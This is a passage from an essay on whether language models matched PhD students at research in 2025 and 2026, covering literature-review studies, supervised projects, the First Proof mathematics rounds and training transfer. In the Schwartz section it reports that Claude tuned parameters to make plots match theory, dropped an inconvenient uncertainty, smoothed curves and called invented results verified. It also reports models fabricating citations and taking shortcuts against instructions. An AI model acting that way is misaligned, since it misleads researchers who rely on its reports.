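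Sixteen experts, including the twelve writers, then compared the human answers to 108 questions with answers from three systems. Nobody judged answers to their own questions.

| System | Preferred the system | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

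GPT-4o easily beat the humans when it could search. Without search, it lost to them and invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine.

The judges mostly preferred OpenScholar because its answers covered more material. The answers were also much longer, but length explains little of the result. In the version that Nature published in February 2026, they averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the system, against 424 for the humans, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). When Asai and colleagues cut 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words, the judges still rated 75% of them as good as the human answers or better, compared with 76.8% at full length.

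A more serious weakness is that the judges spent only about five minutes on each comparison, so they may have rewarded good writing without checking the facts. Some complained that the system cited outdated or less relevant papers. The students and postdocs had also spent only an hour on each answer, whereas the literature review for a thesis can take months. The researchers themselves caution that such systems cannot fully automate the work (Nature Asia, 2026).

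Even so, this test fits the wording of the forecast unusually well, because it compared language models with PhD students on questions about research in the students' own subjects. If literature questions count, the forecast came true in 2024 for models that could search, but these questions are about what other researchers have already found.

### Supervised projects in late 2025

In autumn 2025, students in a graduate astronomy course used language models to help with unsolved problems about galaxies. Most used them for five to ten hours, and everyone had a draft paper by the end of the semester. Only about half thought the models had saved them time. About a fifth of the time, the models gave false citations, links or summaries of papers. The models also had trouble getting data out of astronomical archives, and they often repeated oversimplified assumptions after a student had corrected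 them. All this rests on the students' impressions, and someone writing a first paper can't easily tell how long it would have taken without help.

That December, Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who wrote *Vibe physics*, got much more out of a model when he tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do a project of the kind he gives second-year PhD students. The project concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris when electrons and positrons collide. At one point in the distribution of this number, the usual approximations fail, and the task was to correct the theory's prediction there. Schwartz chose the project because he was confident that he could do it himself.

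He first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and every leading model failed. He then guided Claude step by step using only written instructions, never editing its files or pasting in his own calculations. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 together drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude kept a summary of each completed task in a separate file so it could look up earlier results. After three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional.

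The draft was full of errors that only an expert would have found. Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree with the theory. It had left out one source of uncertainty because the resulting variations looked too large, then smoothed the curve. The most serious error was that it had copied the central formula, on which every later result depended, from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this mistake, although Claude could fix it once he pointed it out. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

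After two weeks and 110 drafts, he had a paper that he considers a valuable contribution to the field. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months alone, so Claude made him roughly 6 to 11 times faster. He thinks it would have taken one to two years with a second-year student.

On these estimates, a student would have slowed him down considerably. Professors supervise such students mainly to train them, so a model can be far more useful than a second-year student and still be well below the level of a PhD graduate. He judged that models reached first-year level around August 2025 and second-year level by December. This is one physicist's opinion of one project he had picked, and it was published by Anthropic, which makes Claude. But his description of the model's failures is detailed and unflattering, which makes the rest easier to believe.

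### First Proof

A supervised project can't show how much the model would have managed alone. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this with unpublished mathematics. The eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February 2026. The proofs had never been online, so no model could have memorized them.

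On 14 February, OpenAI released attempts at all ten problems. The company says in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its proofs have a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its proof of problem 2 was correct, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

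Nobody can give a definitive count for this round. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers set no rules for how people should use AI on the problems and graded nothing. OpenAI's researchers gave the model limited supervision and sometimes prompted it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Nature notes that outsiders could not check whether humans had helped any of the systems. The figure of five is OpenAI's own estimate, based on feedback from experts.

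The organisers ran the next two rounds under much stricter conditions.

| Round in 2026 | Systems | Conditions | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Open to anyone | No rules on human help, no grading | At least 5, by OpenAI's estimate |
| March to June | Four | Referees graded the proofs | 6 by the best system, 7 by at least one |
| October | Five | 24 hours for all ten problems, no human help | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

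*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, gives the October scores and the total of seven for the second round. Nine of the survey's authors disclose that they helped develop one of the four systems in that round. The organisers published the referees' reasons, so readers can check the survey's account against them.

The two graded rounds used different problems and standards, so the rise from six to nine solved problems is only a rough measure of progress. In the second round, a problem counted as solved if referees considered the proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. In the third, it counted as solved if a system's average score from the referees was at least 0.5.

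In the third round, wrong proofs could also get negative marks, while a blank page or an honest partial result got zero for correctness. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one, a system that solved six problems and gave wrong proofs for the other four would score 2, while one that left those four blank would score 6. The penalty reflects the hours experts spend finding mistakes in convincing proofs.

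No students took part in First Proof. OpenAI said a university department working in the right areas could conceivably solve many of the first-round problems in a week, a much higher standard than a single student. It is hard to imagine any PhD student solving nine such problems in a day. But mathematicians had chosen every problem and stated it precisely, and a person had already found a proof for each one. In the third round, that human proof could be at most twelve pages long.

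### A thesis chapter in two hours

In spring 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered previously unanswered questions. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes giving the model problems from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sums of whole numbers.

Adding every pair of numbers in the set {0, 1, 2}, including each number to itself, gives five different sums, from 0 to 4. The set {0, 1, 3} gives six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). A set of k whole numbers can give any number of different sums from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2ᵏ are enough to produce every count in this range, and asked whether smaller numbers would do.

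ChatGPT found a construction in 17 minutes in which the largest number grows only in proportion to k². For k = 20, k² is 400, while 2ᵏ is more than a million. Nathanson's construction in effect uses the powers of 2, because no two pairs of them have the same sum. ChatGPT replaced them with a more compact set that has the same property. Mathematicians already knew about such sets, so ChatGPT made sensible use of existing knowledge.

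The harder question concerns sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built sets with the required numbers of sums, using geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, which grow exponentially. Neighbouring terms in such a series produce coincidences like

4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0

Each coincidence means that two different choices of numbers give the same sum, and Rajagopal's proof depends on having the right number of them. ChatGPT found a way to keep this kind of coincidence without the exponential growth. It starts with numbers u₁, …, uᵣ whose short sums never coincide except in trivial ways, and then adds four times each of them:

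{u₁, …, uᵣ, 4u₁, …, 4uᵣ}

Each u still satisfies u + u + u + u = 4u, but no number has to be four times the one before it, so the numbers can all be much smaller. The set has about half as many coincidences as a geometric series of the same length, and that was enough.

Rajagopal checked the proof and called it almost certainly correct. He thought the idea was original, and said he would have been very proud to have come up with it after a week or two of thinking. Gowers thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD thesis. The work on sums of more than two numbers took just under two hours, including ChatGPT's write-up.

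Gowers says he contributed no mathematics himself, but Rajagopal did. Rajagopal's paper supplied most of the proof, and he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether smaller numbers could behave like a geometric series, which is the question the new idea answers. A good supervisor gives a student this sort of help. Gowers had also looked for questions that might be easy. A paper that introduces a new topic often asks more questions than its author has time to try, which is why supervisors used to give such papers to beginners.

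### A model and a first-year student on the same problem

In *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, Sara Fish (2026) compared a model with herself as a PhD student. In 2020, two senior researchers had written a five-page manuscript about an unsolved problem and then stopped. Fish joined them later as a first-year PhD student, and the three published a better result in 2025. In May 2026, she gave the old manuscript to GPT-5.5 Pro to see whether it would get as far.

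In the problem, a planner chooses which public goods to offer, such as parks or libraries. Each person uses their favourite among those on offer. The choice is stable if each good on offer has at least t users and, for each good not on offer, fewer than u people would prefer it to the one they use.

Suppose nine people choose among three goods. Three of them rank the goods 1, 2, 3, another three rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Let t be 4. If the planner offers only good 1, all nine use it, but six would prefer good 3. This is stable if u is 7 but not if u is 6. Offering two goods doesn't help, because one of them would have only three users.

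The researchers wanted to know how large the ratio (u − 1)/(t − 1) must be to guarantee a stable choice whatever people prefer. An example with no stable choice gives a lower bound, and a proof that a stable choice always exists gives an upper bound. The example above shows that a ratio of 5/3 isn't enough. In the table, g is the number of goods and is at least 7.

| Version | Lower bound (higher is better) | Upper bound (lower is better) |
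|---|---|---|
| Manuscript of 2020 | 2 | g − 1 |
| Paper of 2025, with the student | 2.09 | g − 2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, from the 2020 manuscript | 2 | g − 2 |

The model matched the student's upper bound in all three attempts, each taking about half an hour, but didn't improve the lower bound. The manuscript contained a false conjecture that a ratio of 2 is always enough, so Fish tried three more times and told the model to ignore it. Two of these attempts made no progress, and the third produced a flawed proof. Fish concluded that the model was slightly less effective than she had been.

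When she gave it the published paper instead, all ten attempts beat the paper's lower bound, and eight reached 2.5. In one run, a second model supervised the first and repeatedly prompted it to find a higher bound, and the bound rose to 2.67. Two similar runs got stuck. Eight of ten attempts to improve the upper bound achieved almost nothing, but one that included her hints lowered it substantially, for example from 18 to about 14.4 with 20 goods.

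So the model was better at extending a counterexample than at finding the first one, even after Fish had told it that the conjecture was probably false. She calls the student's advantage fragile, because the model had the right idea of searching for examples by computer but didn't pursue it far enough.

This comparison involves one student and one problem, and the conditions weren't equal. The student had the advantage of working with two senior colleagues, whereas the model got a single prompt. The model's advantage was that it could browse the web, where the 2025 paper was available, although Fish saw no sign that it had searched for the paper.

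The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes a broader but less formal trial with models of the same generation. Its author, a researcher in statistical genetics, keeps a list of projects suitable for a PhD rotation, a short laboratory stay at the start of a doctorate. He gave nine of them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which could browse the web and run code. The models took about 15 minutes per project, and the whole trial cost about $60.

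He thought each of the 18 results would have been impressive from a student after one or two months of full-time work. None was particularly elegant, and the models sometimes took shortcuts that departed from his instructions. In two cases a model used an existing method that he hadn't thought of, and it worked very well. No student did the same projects, so he was comparing the models with students he remembered. His estimate is also rough, since later in the same post he puts the student work at three months.

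The Infinitesimal will also count a rise in such surprises the following year, even from two in 18 to four, as evidence of a real change in how research works. That rise is too small to show much, because if each result has a two-in-18 chance of being a surprise, four or more out of 18 would turn up about 13% of the time without any improvement in the models.

### Open problems

Some of the best-known claims of 2026 concern problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, such as those posed by Paul Erdős, many of which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. According to Gowers, in many of the early "solutions" a model had found that the answer was already in the literature or followed easily from known results. Later, models began to find short arguments that people had missed, often because few had tried the problem. Verifying such a claim therefore requires searching old papers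 as well as checking the proof.

In *Large Language Models in Math*, Aaron Pixton (2026) names two favourites among the important problems that models have solved with seemingly little human help. One is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The other is a construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere.

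At the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the solutions came from an internal version of Astra and cost less than $2,000 each at the prices of an earlier model. OpenAI released versions of the results in Lean, so people only need to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems.

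Willison noticed that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the number of problems the model failed to solve. If the company tried 20 problems at $2,000 each, the model solved half of them, at $4,000 per solution. If it tried 1,000, the model solved 1%, at $200,000 per solution. The proofs would be equally valid in both cases, but a mathematician with one particular problem to solve would have a much better chance in the first. Pixton thinks the success rate is quite low on problems that there is reason to believe are hard.

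### Choosing, checking and writing up

Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, used language models fairly often in August 2026, but he doubted that they sped up his research by more than about 15%. They saved him time on coding, formatting and finding papers, but those tasks had never taken up much of it. If such tasks fill 13% of a mathematician's week, even a model that did them instantly would leave 87% of the work, so research would go only 1/0.87 = 1.15 times as fast.

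His work is limited by his own understanding, and the models helped much less with that. He found them good at telling him whether he had missed something simple, such as an easy counterexample, but poor at explaining papers. Their summaries were either padded with unimportant details or so short that they became wrong. He thought some of these conversations began to help his understanding more than they hindered it in 2026, so at the end of 2025 he would hardly have traded a good student for a model.

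The gap between Pixton's estimate of 15% and the tenfold gain that Schwartz reports makes more sense given the different work they were doing. Schwartz had a long calculation with a known method and a clear goal. In many of Pixton's problems, the goal is to find a good formula or a nice description of something, and part of the difficulty is recognising one.

Checking a model's work takes up much of the time the model saves. Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement he cared about, and it produced a four-step argument. The first step contained a useful observation. He spent a few days trying to repair the other three before he gave up and found a better argument himself. He now often doesn't check a long proof by a model if he can't quickly see an interesting idea in it.

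Models can't yet check research reliably, although Lean can do part of the checking in mathematics. The Infinitesimal had GPT-5.5 and Claude judge which of them had done better on each of the nine rotation projects. GPT-5.5 chose its own work seven times and Claude chose its own eight times, so they agreed on at most three projects.

Writing up results is easier for models, at least as far as format goes. ChatGPT turned its longer results into preprints in 30 to 50 minutes each, and Gowers thought the final result would certainly have been publishable if a human had produced it. But Schwartz found that Claude's first draft read like notes, and that Claude repeatedly left out results it had already obtained.

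In all of these tests, a person chose the question. Schwartz thinks models lack taste, the sense of which problems might prove fruitful. Fish saw something similar when GPT-5.5 Pro made only trivial improvements unless she gave it hints to go further. According to The Infinitesimal, a model that has finished a project and is asked for the next step tends to combine existing ideas or apply the same method to new data. A first-year PhD student may be no better at choosing problems, but is supposed to learn how by the end of the degree.

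### The verdict for 2025 and for late 2026

Whether models had matched PhD students depends on the part of research and on the date.

| Part of research | End of 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from the literature | Better than an hour's work by a student or postdoc, with search | At least as good |
| Carrying out a well-defined project | About second-year level in one case, under an expert's close supervision | Often comparable to a month or more of a beginner's work |
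| Proving a stated research result | No controlled test | Better than an ordinary student, in mathematics |
| Checking the work | Unreliable | Reliable only where software such as Lean can do it |
| Choosing the question | No evidence of student level | No evidence of student level |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was mostly wrong about research tasks. Models could beat students on literature questions, and an expert could guide one through a second-year project. But that December Claude invented results and called them verified, which would be unacceptable from a doctoral student. The astronomy students, who were less experienced and so less able to catch such mistakes, benefited much less from their models.

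Less than a year later, the forecast looks much better for research that involves proving a precise mathematical statement. The best systems of October 2026 would probably beat most PhD students in the relevant field at this, and do so in hours. There is much less evidence for other subjects, and it comes mainly from supervisors judging projects they had chosen themselves.

Pfau's own bet was that by mid-2026 students would take at least half of their questions to a language model. Testing it would require counting the questions students ask, but these studies measured only how well models do the work.

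## What olympiad success shows about transferable reasoning

By October 2026 the best language models could prove research results that most PhD students could not. The olympiad gold of July 2025 was not necessarily an early sign of this ability, because the laboratories could have trained their models separately for each kind of work. A forecaster therefore has to judge how strong the gold is as evidence about reasoning in other fields.

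### How far a gold should move an opinion

Let T be the claim that the approach behind an olympiad system also produces skill at hard problems in other fields. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a gold as evidence for T depends on a likelihood ratio:

L = P(gold if T is true) / P(gold if T is false)

The new odds on T are the old odds multiplied by L.

Suppose Maria gives T a probability of 30% before the contest, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If she thinks a gold is 1.2 times as likely when T is true as when it is false, a gold raises her odds to 0.51, a probability of about 34%. If she thinks it is four times as likely, her odds rise to 1.71, a probability of about 63%.

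Olympiad gold is weaker evidence of transferable reasoning when a system could easily win it without skills that carry over to other tasks. This matters more than how hard gold is to win. AlphaGeometry relies on an engine for plane geometry, which works equally well whether or not reasoning transfers to other subjects. Success by a narrow solver like this is therefore usually about as likely either way, so it provides little evidence of transfer. A general model has no such engine and learned its mathematics along with everything else, so its gold is better evidence that its training produces broad skill.

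That evidence is weaker if the laboratory trained the model heavily on olympiad problems or if the exam was easy, since either would help a model win without broad skill. If the laboratory doesn't disclose its methods, Maria has to allow for heavy training. The invented figures below show how much difference this can make.

| System | Gold if T is true | Gold if T is false | Ratio | 30% becomes |
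|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow solver | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| General model, ordinary training | 40% | 10% | 4 | 63% |
| General model, heavy olympiad training | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| General model, training undisclosed | 50% | 25% | 2 | 46% |
| General model, easy paper | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 41% |

The undisclosed case assumes an even chance of ordinary and heavy training, so its figures are the averages of those two rows.

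Maria also shouldn't count the two 2025 golds as independent evidence. OpenAI's and Google's models were of the same kind and solved the same five problems, so the second gold added little evidence to the first. Applying a likelihood ratio of 4 once for each company would raise her probability to 87%, which is too high.

### What the 2025 problems required

Before the contest, Epoch AI described what it would learn from different results. Assuming Google released a result, it gave a system like AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold but only a 5% chance of impressing anyone with its creativity. Nearly all of the 70% came from the possibility that the exam would reward persistence.

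This low opinion came from a close look at AlphaProof's most admired result, its proof of problem 6 at the 2024 olympiad. People solve that problem by proving general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly to build a long case-by-case argument. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' grading guide looks like AlphaProof's.

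Epoch AI expected less from general models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. It thought a gold would show that language models had improved at writing proofs, which would help mathematicians but perhaps few others. A creative solution would have impressed it much more, but it gave only a 5% chance that a model would either produce one or solve problem 3 or 6.

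Two models then solved problem 3. Read literally, the 5% event happened, which costs the forecast 4.32 bits. But the problem was much easier than its position suggests. It concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers for which

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾

for all a and b, and asks for the smallest c such that f(n) is never more than cn. The answer is 4, and most of the proof consists of trying the obvious substitutions. Putting a = b = n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Substituting prime numbers shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

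Take the possibility that f(p) = 1 for odd primes, and suppose that some odd prime r divides f(n). Putting a = n and b = r, we find that r must divide

rⁿ − f(r)ᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rⁿ − 1

This is impossible, because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2. OpenAI's model used this argument. The remaining steps are to show that f(n) is at most 4n and to find a function that reaches this limit.

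After the contest, Epoch AI concluded that the result showed little about new abilities. On Chen's difficulty scale, the five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The only unsolved problem was rated 50. A new ability would have shown on problems rated between 25 and 50, but the exam had none. This was bad luck, since only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

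Epoch AI's argument implies that someone who already knew about Deep Think's result in May should use a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the July gold. Someone who hadn't followed AI since 2023 should update much more, but because of everything that had happened in between rather than the gold itself. The gold is also weaker evidence of transferable reasoning because Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof did, solved the same five problems, so a narrow solver could evidently have won gold on this exam too.

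Epoch AI also found the proofs unremarkable. Chen covers the key step of problem 1 in one sentence, while the gold-winning models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that the models lack spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to work around this.

Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who had underestimated the first round of First Proof, thinks people shouldn't dismiss proofs for being tedious. In an interview with Epoch AI, held by March 2026, he said the ability to grind is valuable to a mathematician and gave the example of the four colour theorem, which people proved by having a computer check a huge number of cases. He is right that a tedious proof is still a proof, but skill at such proofs will carry over only to problems that can be solved the same way. For T, that limit matters more than whether the proofs are good mathematics.

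Epoch AI did see one real advance, in reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and none of the five proofs had logical gaps. Public models could already solve some problems of this difficulty, but only on some attempts. A model with a 60% chance of solving each of five problems has about an 8% chance of solving all five, while a model with a 95% chance on each has about a 77% chance. Such an improvement would help in any long task where one mistake can ruin the rest.

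The objection that the exam was too easy doesn't apply to the perfect scores claimed in 2026, which required solving the two problems that hardly any student solved. Doubts about training remain, because neither company disclosed enough for outsiders to judge how heavily its system had been prepared for the contest.

### Whether the training applies elsewhere

OpenAI said that its 2025 gold came from general techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check. If so, its model's reasoning is more likely to transfer to other fields than that of any earlier olympiad system. But OpenAI had also trained the model on specially collected mathematical data, and nobody outside the company can measure how much the techniques and the data each contributed.

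"General" can also describe either a technique that a company can reuse in law or chemistry, given suitable problems and a way to grade the answers, or a model that gets better at law and chemistry after training on mathematics alone. OpenAI's statements mostly support the claim that its techniques are general. Only the model's improvement in other fields is transfer in the sense used so far, and it would save far more work because nobody would need to collect problems in every field.

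In a forum debate after the announcement, one participant thought the gold strongly suggested that models of about the current size might be enough for general intelligence. The participant argued that olympiad problems are close to the limit of human ability, and that it is less clear whether a proof is acceptable than whether a number is right. Most technical problems are like this, so similar training should soon work on them as well. In the participant's view, models still lacked a way to keep learning over months of work on one problem.

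A critic replied that the argument depended on calling mathematics a "general domain". Someone who can do half the things in a domain may have general competence in it, or may be competent in one part and hopeless in the rest. The critic compared this with self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Self-play works very well for Go, but that doesn't mean people are close to getting everything from it that evolution or a child at play gets.

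The optimist then made the narrower claim that solving olympiad problems takes much the same kinds of mental steps as solving other technical problems, so training that works for one should work for the others, as long as people can adapt it. This claim is more reasonable, but the two disagreed mostly about whether people can adapt the training.

No program can reliably check a proof written in ordinary language, but experts can judge it from the text alone, and they nearly always agree in the end about whether it is valid. By contrast, a chemist often can't tell from the text whether a proposed synthesis will work, and two historians may never agree about the causes of a war. The olympiad gold is therefore fairly good evidence of how well models can do tasks where experts share clear standards and need only the written answer, such as finding a flaw in a statistical argument, but weaker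 evidence of how well they can do other tasks.

Two experiments outside mathematics used a language model as judge to give rewards, and their results differed. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model mostly on technical questions, with the judge scoring answers against a marking scheme. The model's score rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA, but only from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH. Blind guessing gets 25% on GPQA, so the model started with no measurable skill there and still had little after training. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training this way on science questions brought no meaningful improvement on GPQA's diamond set. Its developers suspected that the judge's grades weren't good enough, or that the questions covered too little science.

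A narrow system's training method may also be useful in other fields, even if the system itself isn't. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Google had trained Deep Think partly on data generated by AlphaProof. Google's description of the training is too brief to confirm this, but if it did, a narrow solver helped a general model win gold. For someone interested in methods, a gold by a narrow solver can therefore justify a ratio well above 1.2. So far, though, such methods have spread most easily between fields where a program can check the result, from board games to formal proofs, then to programming and short-answer mathematics.

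### Litt on hours, months and uneven ability

On the day Google announced its gold, Litt called the achievement obviously immensely impressive but warned against reading too much into it. He pointed out that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours per problem, whereas good mathematical research takes months or years (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He thought that probably much the same obstacles keep AI from doing research as from doing many other jobs, including difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards and a shortage of training data.

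In his interview with Epoch AI, Litt was less keen on using human time to measure difficulty. A professional mathematician might take longer than a good contestant to solve an olympiad problem, because the contestant knows a small set of techniques will suffice. What mathematicians do during the months they spend on a problem matters more. They play with an unfamiliar object, work out examples and gradually develop an intuition for it. Litt first came across one of his problems in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that someone else had proved only in 2023. A model can read a paper about a new kind of object, but he doubted that it could develop that intuition without further training.

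His other argument bears more directly on T. He said that models make a real attempt to solve problems in combinatorics, but in algebraic geometry they mostly look for the result, or something very close to it, in the literature and then add one or two steps. A graduate student who knew as much algebraic geometry as a model would reason much further. If a model's reasoning doesn't carry over from one branch of mathematics to another, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to biology.

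Litt said this was an impression rather than a measurement. He guessed that experts at OpenAI had supplied plenty of training data in fields such as optimization, which may explain the unevenness. It may also reflect the small number of leading models. Every mathematician is better at some subjects than others, and with only three or four models to compare, it is hard to tell a general weakness from a peculiarity of one model.

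He also argued that a test question can measure different things in a person and a model. A student who doesn't know a useful fact has to guess that something like it might be true and then prove it, while a model may remember it. Litt thought that any person who scored as well as the best models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models weren't.

Evidence from Epoch AI seems to support him. Epoch rates FrontierMath problems by how much background knowledge they need, how long and fussy the working is, and how much creativity they require. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or longer working, but its scores didn't correlate with the creativity ratings. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Litt and his interviewers concluded that the test wasn't capturing creativity. The creative problems may also really have been no harder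 for the models, in which case a lack of creativity wasn't what held them back on this test.

Some of the interview soon became outdated. Litt said the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as easy or medium olympiad problems. He gave a 25% chance, or a little more, that by early 2030 AI would regularly produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals, for about $100,000 each. Within months of the interview, models had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which is much harder to dismiss as a contest problem. The gap between problems that take hours and problems that take months was real in 2025, but it was a poor predictor of how long the gap would last.

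### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Several groups have tested transfer directly by training a model further on mathematics alone. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in two ways on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems.

One copy learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct final answers. Another learned by imitation, copying correct solutions written by a larger model.

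| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 9.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

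The two copies gained about equally in mathematics, but the one trained by reinforcement also improved on every other score, while the one trained by imitation got much worse on some. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 reasoning models released by other groups. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other tasks, and training method was a better predictor of transfer than model size.

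Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it was already likely to write, so its habits change little. Imitation pushes it towards another model's style on almost every word. Huan and colleagues took two copies of a model, one trained each way, and asked both to write a resignation email. They then counted the words and word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently. The reinforcement copy's email had 14 and the imitation copy's had 158, including many uses of "Wait", which helps in a hard calculation but not in an email.

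Huan and colleagues compare models by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scores 79.6% on this index for other reasoning tasks. That figure can overstate how much of the improvement carried over, because a relative gain can be huge when the starting score is tiny. The planning score rose to about six times its original value and alone accounts for 87% of the summed relative gains on these tasks.

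That starting score is doubtful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model on the same collection of problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), and measured its planning score before training at 54.3% rather than 10.7%. The difference probably comes from how the two groups ran the test, for example whether they accepted answers in an unexpected format. In the later experiment, the score rose by 12 points instead of 55.

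Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on these problems. The table gives the change in percentage points after reinforcement for each model.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | +11.2 | +4.4 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
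| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | +41.8 | +26.3 |

The two models' scores often changed in opposite directions. Gemma learned little extra mathematics, so it had little to transfer, and its lower scores in science and planning are only weak evidence against transfer. Qwen improved at science and programming but got worse at using tools and following instructions, which is a more worrying sign that reinforcement learning may not be possible without harming other skills.

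Cheng and colleagues explain this by dividing an attempt into two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement removes the strategies that the training problems don't favour and keeps the relative shares of the rest. Suppose a model tries algebra 50% of the time, works through cases 30% of the time and draws a diagram 20% of the time. If mathematics training favours algebra and casework equally, their shares become

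0.5/0.8 = 62.5% and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%

and the model stops drawing diagrams. It will then do better on a new task that needs casework and fail on one that needs a diagram. Transfer therefore depends on whether the new task happens to need the strategies that mathematics rewards.

They also looked at which strategies Qwen used, and the results fit this account fairly well. Over 16 attempts at a question, the model used 3.24 different strategies on average before training and 2.66 afterwards. Even so, 12.7% of its attempts after training used a strategy that had not appeared in its 16 earlier attempts at that question. Some of these may have been strategies the model already used before training, but too rarely to appear in 16 attempts.

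Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in separate runs on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Mathematics training raised its GPQA score from 10.7% to 19.6%, while science training raised it by 27 points. The gain from mathematics is weak evidence of transferable reasoning, because 19.6% is still below what blind guessing would get. The model was probably learning to finish its answers and present them properly rather than to reason about science.

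The same caution applies in the other direction. Training on logic problems alone improved the model's score on a mathematics test by 24 points, compared with 26 points from training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that almost any practice made it use that knowledge. Training on other subjects hardly improved its performance on logic and puzzles, which were probably rarer in that text.

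The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8% on GPQA. A model trained in the reverse order scored only 25.4%, back at the level of guessing, and did worse at mathematics too. A laboratory that trains a model for olympiad gold late in its training could therefore make the model worse at science, unless the laboratory keeps science problems in the mixture.

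Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found larger gains in mathematics from training on puzzles. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters only on puzzles whose answers must satisfy a set of constraints. Its ceiling on a set of hard olympiad-style problems, apparently the share it could solve within 32 attempts, rose from 16% to 36%. The model had presumably seen a lot of mathematics before this training, so the puzzles may have taught it to combine and check steps rather than any new mathematics. Still, T predicts this kind of improvement.

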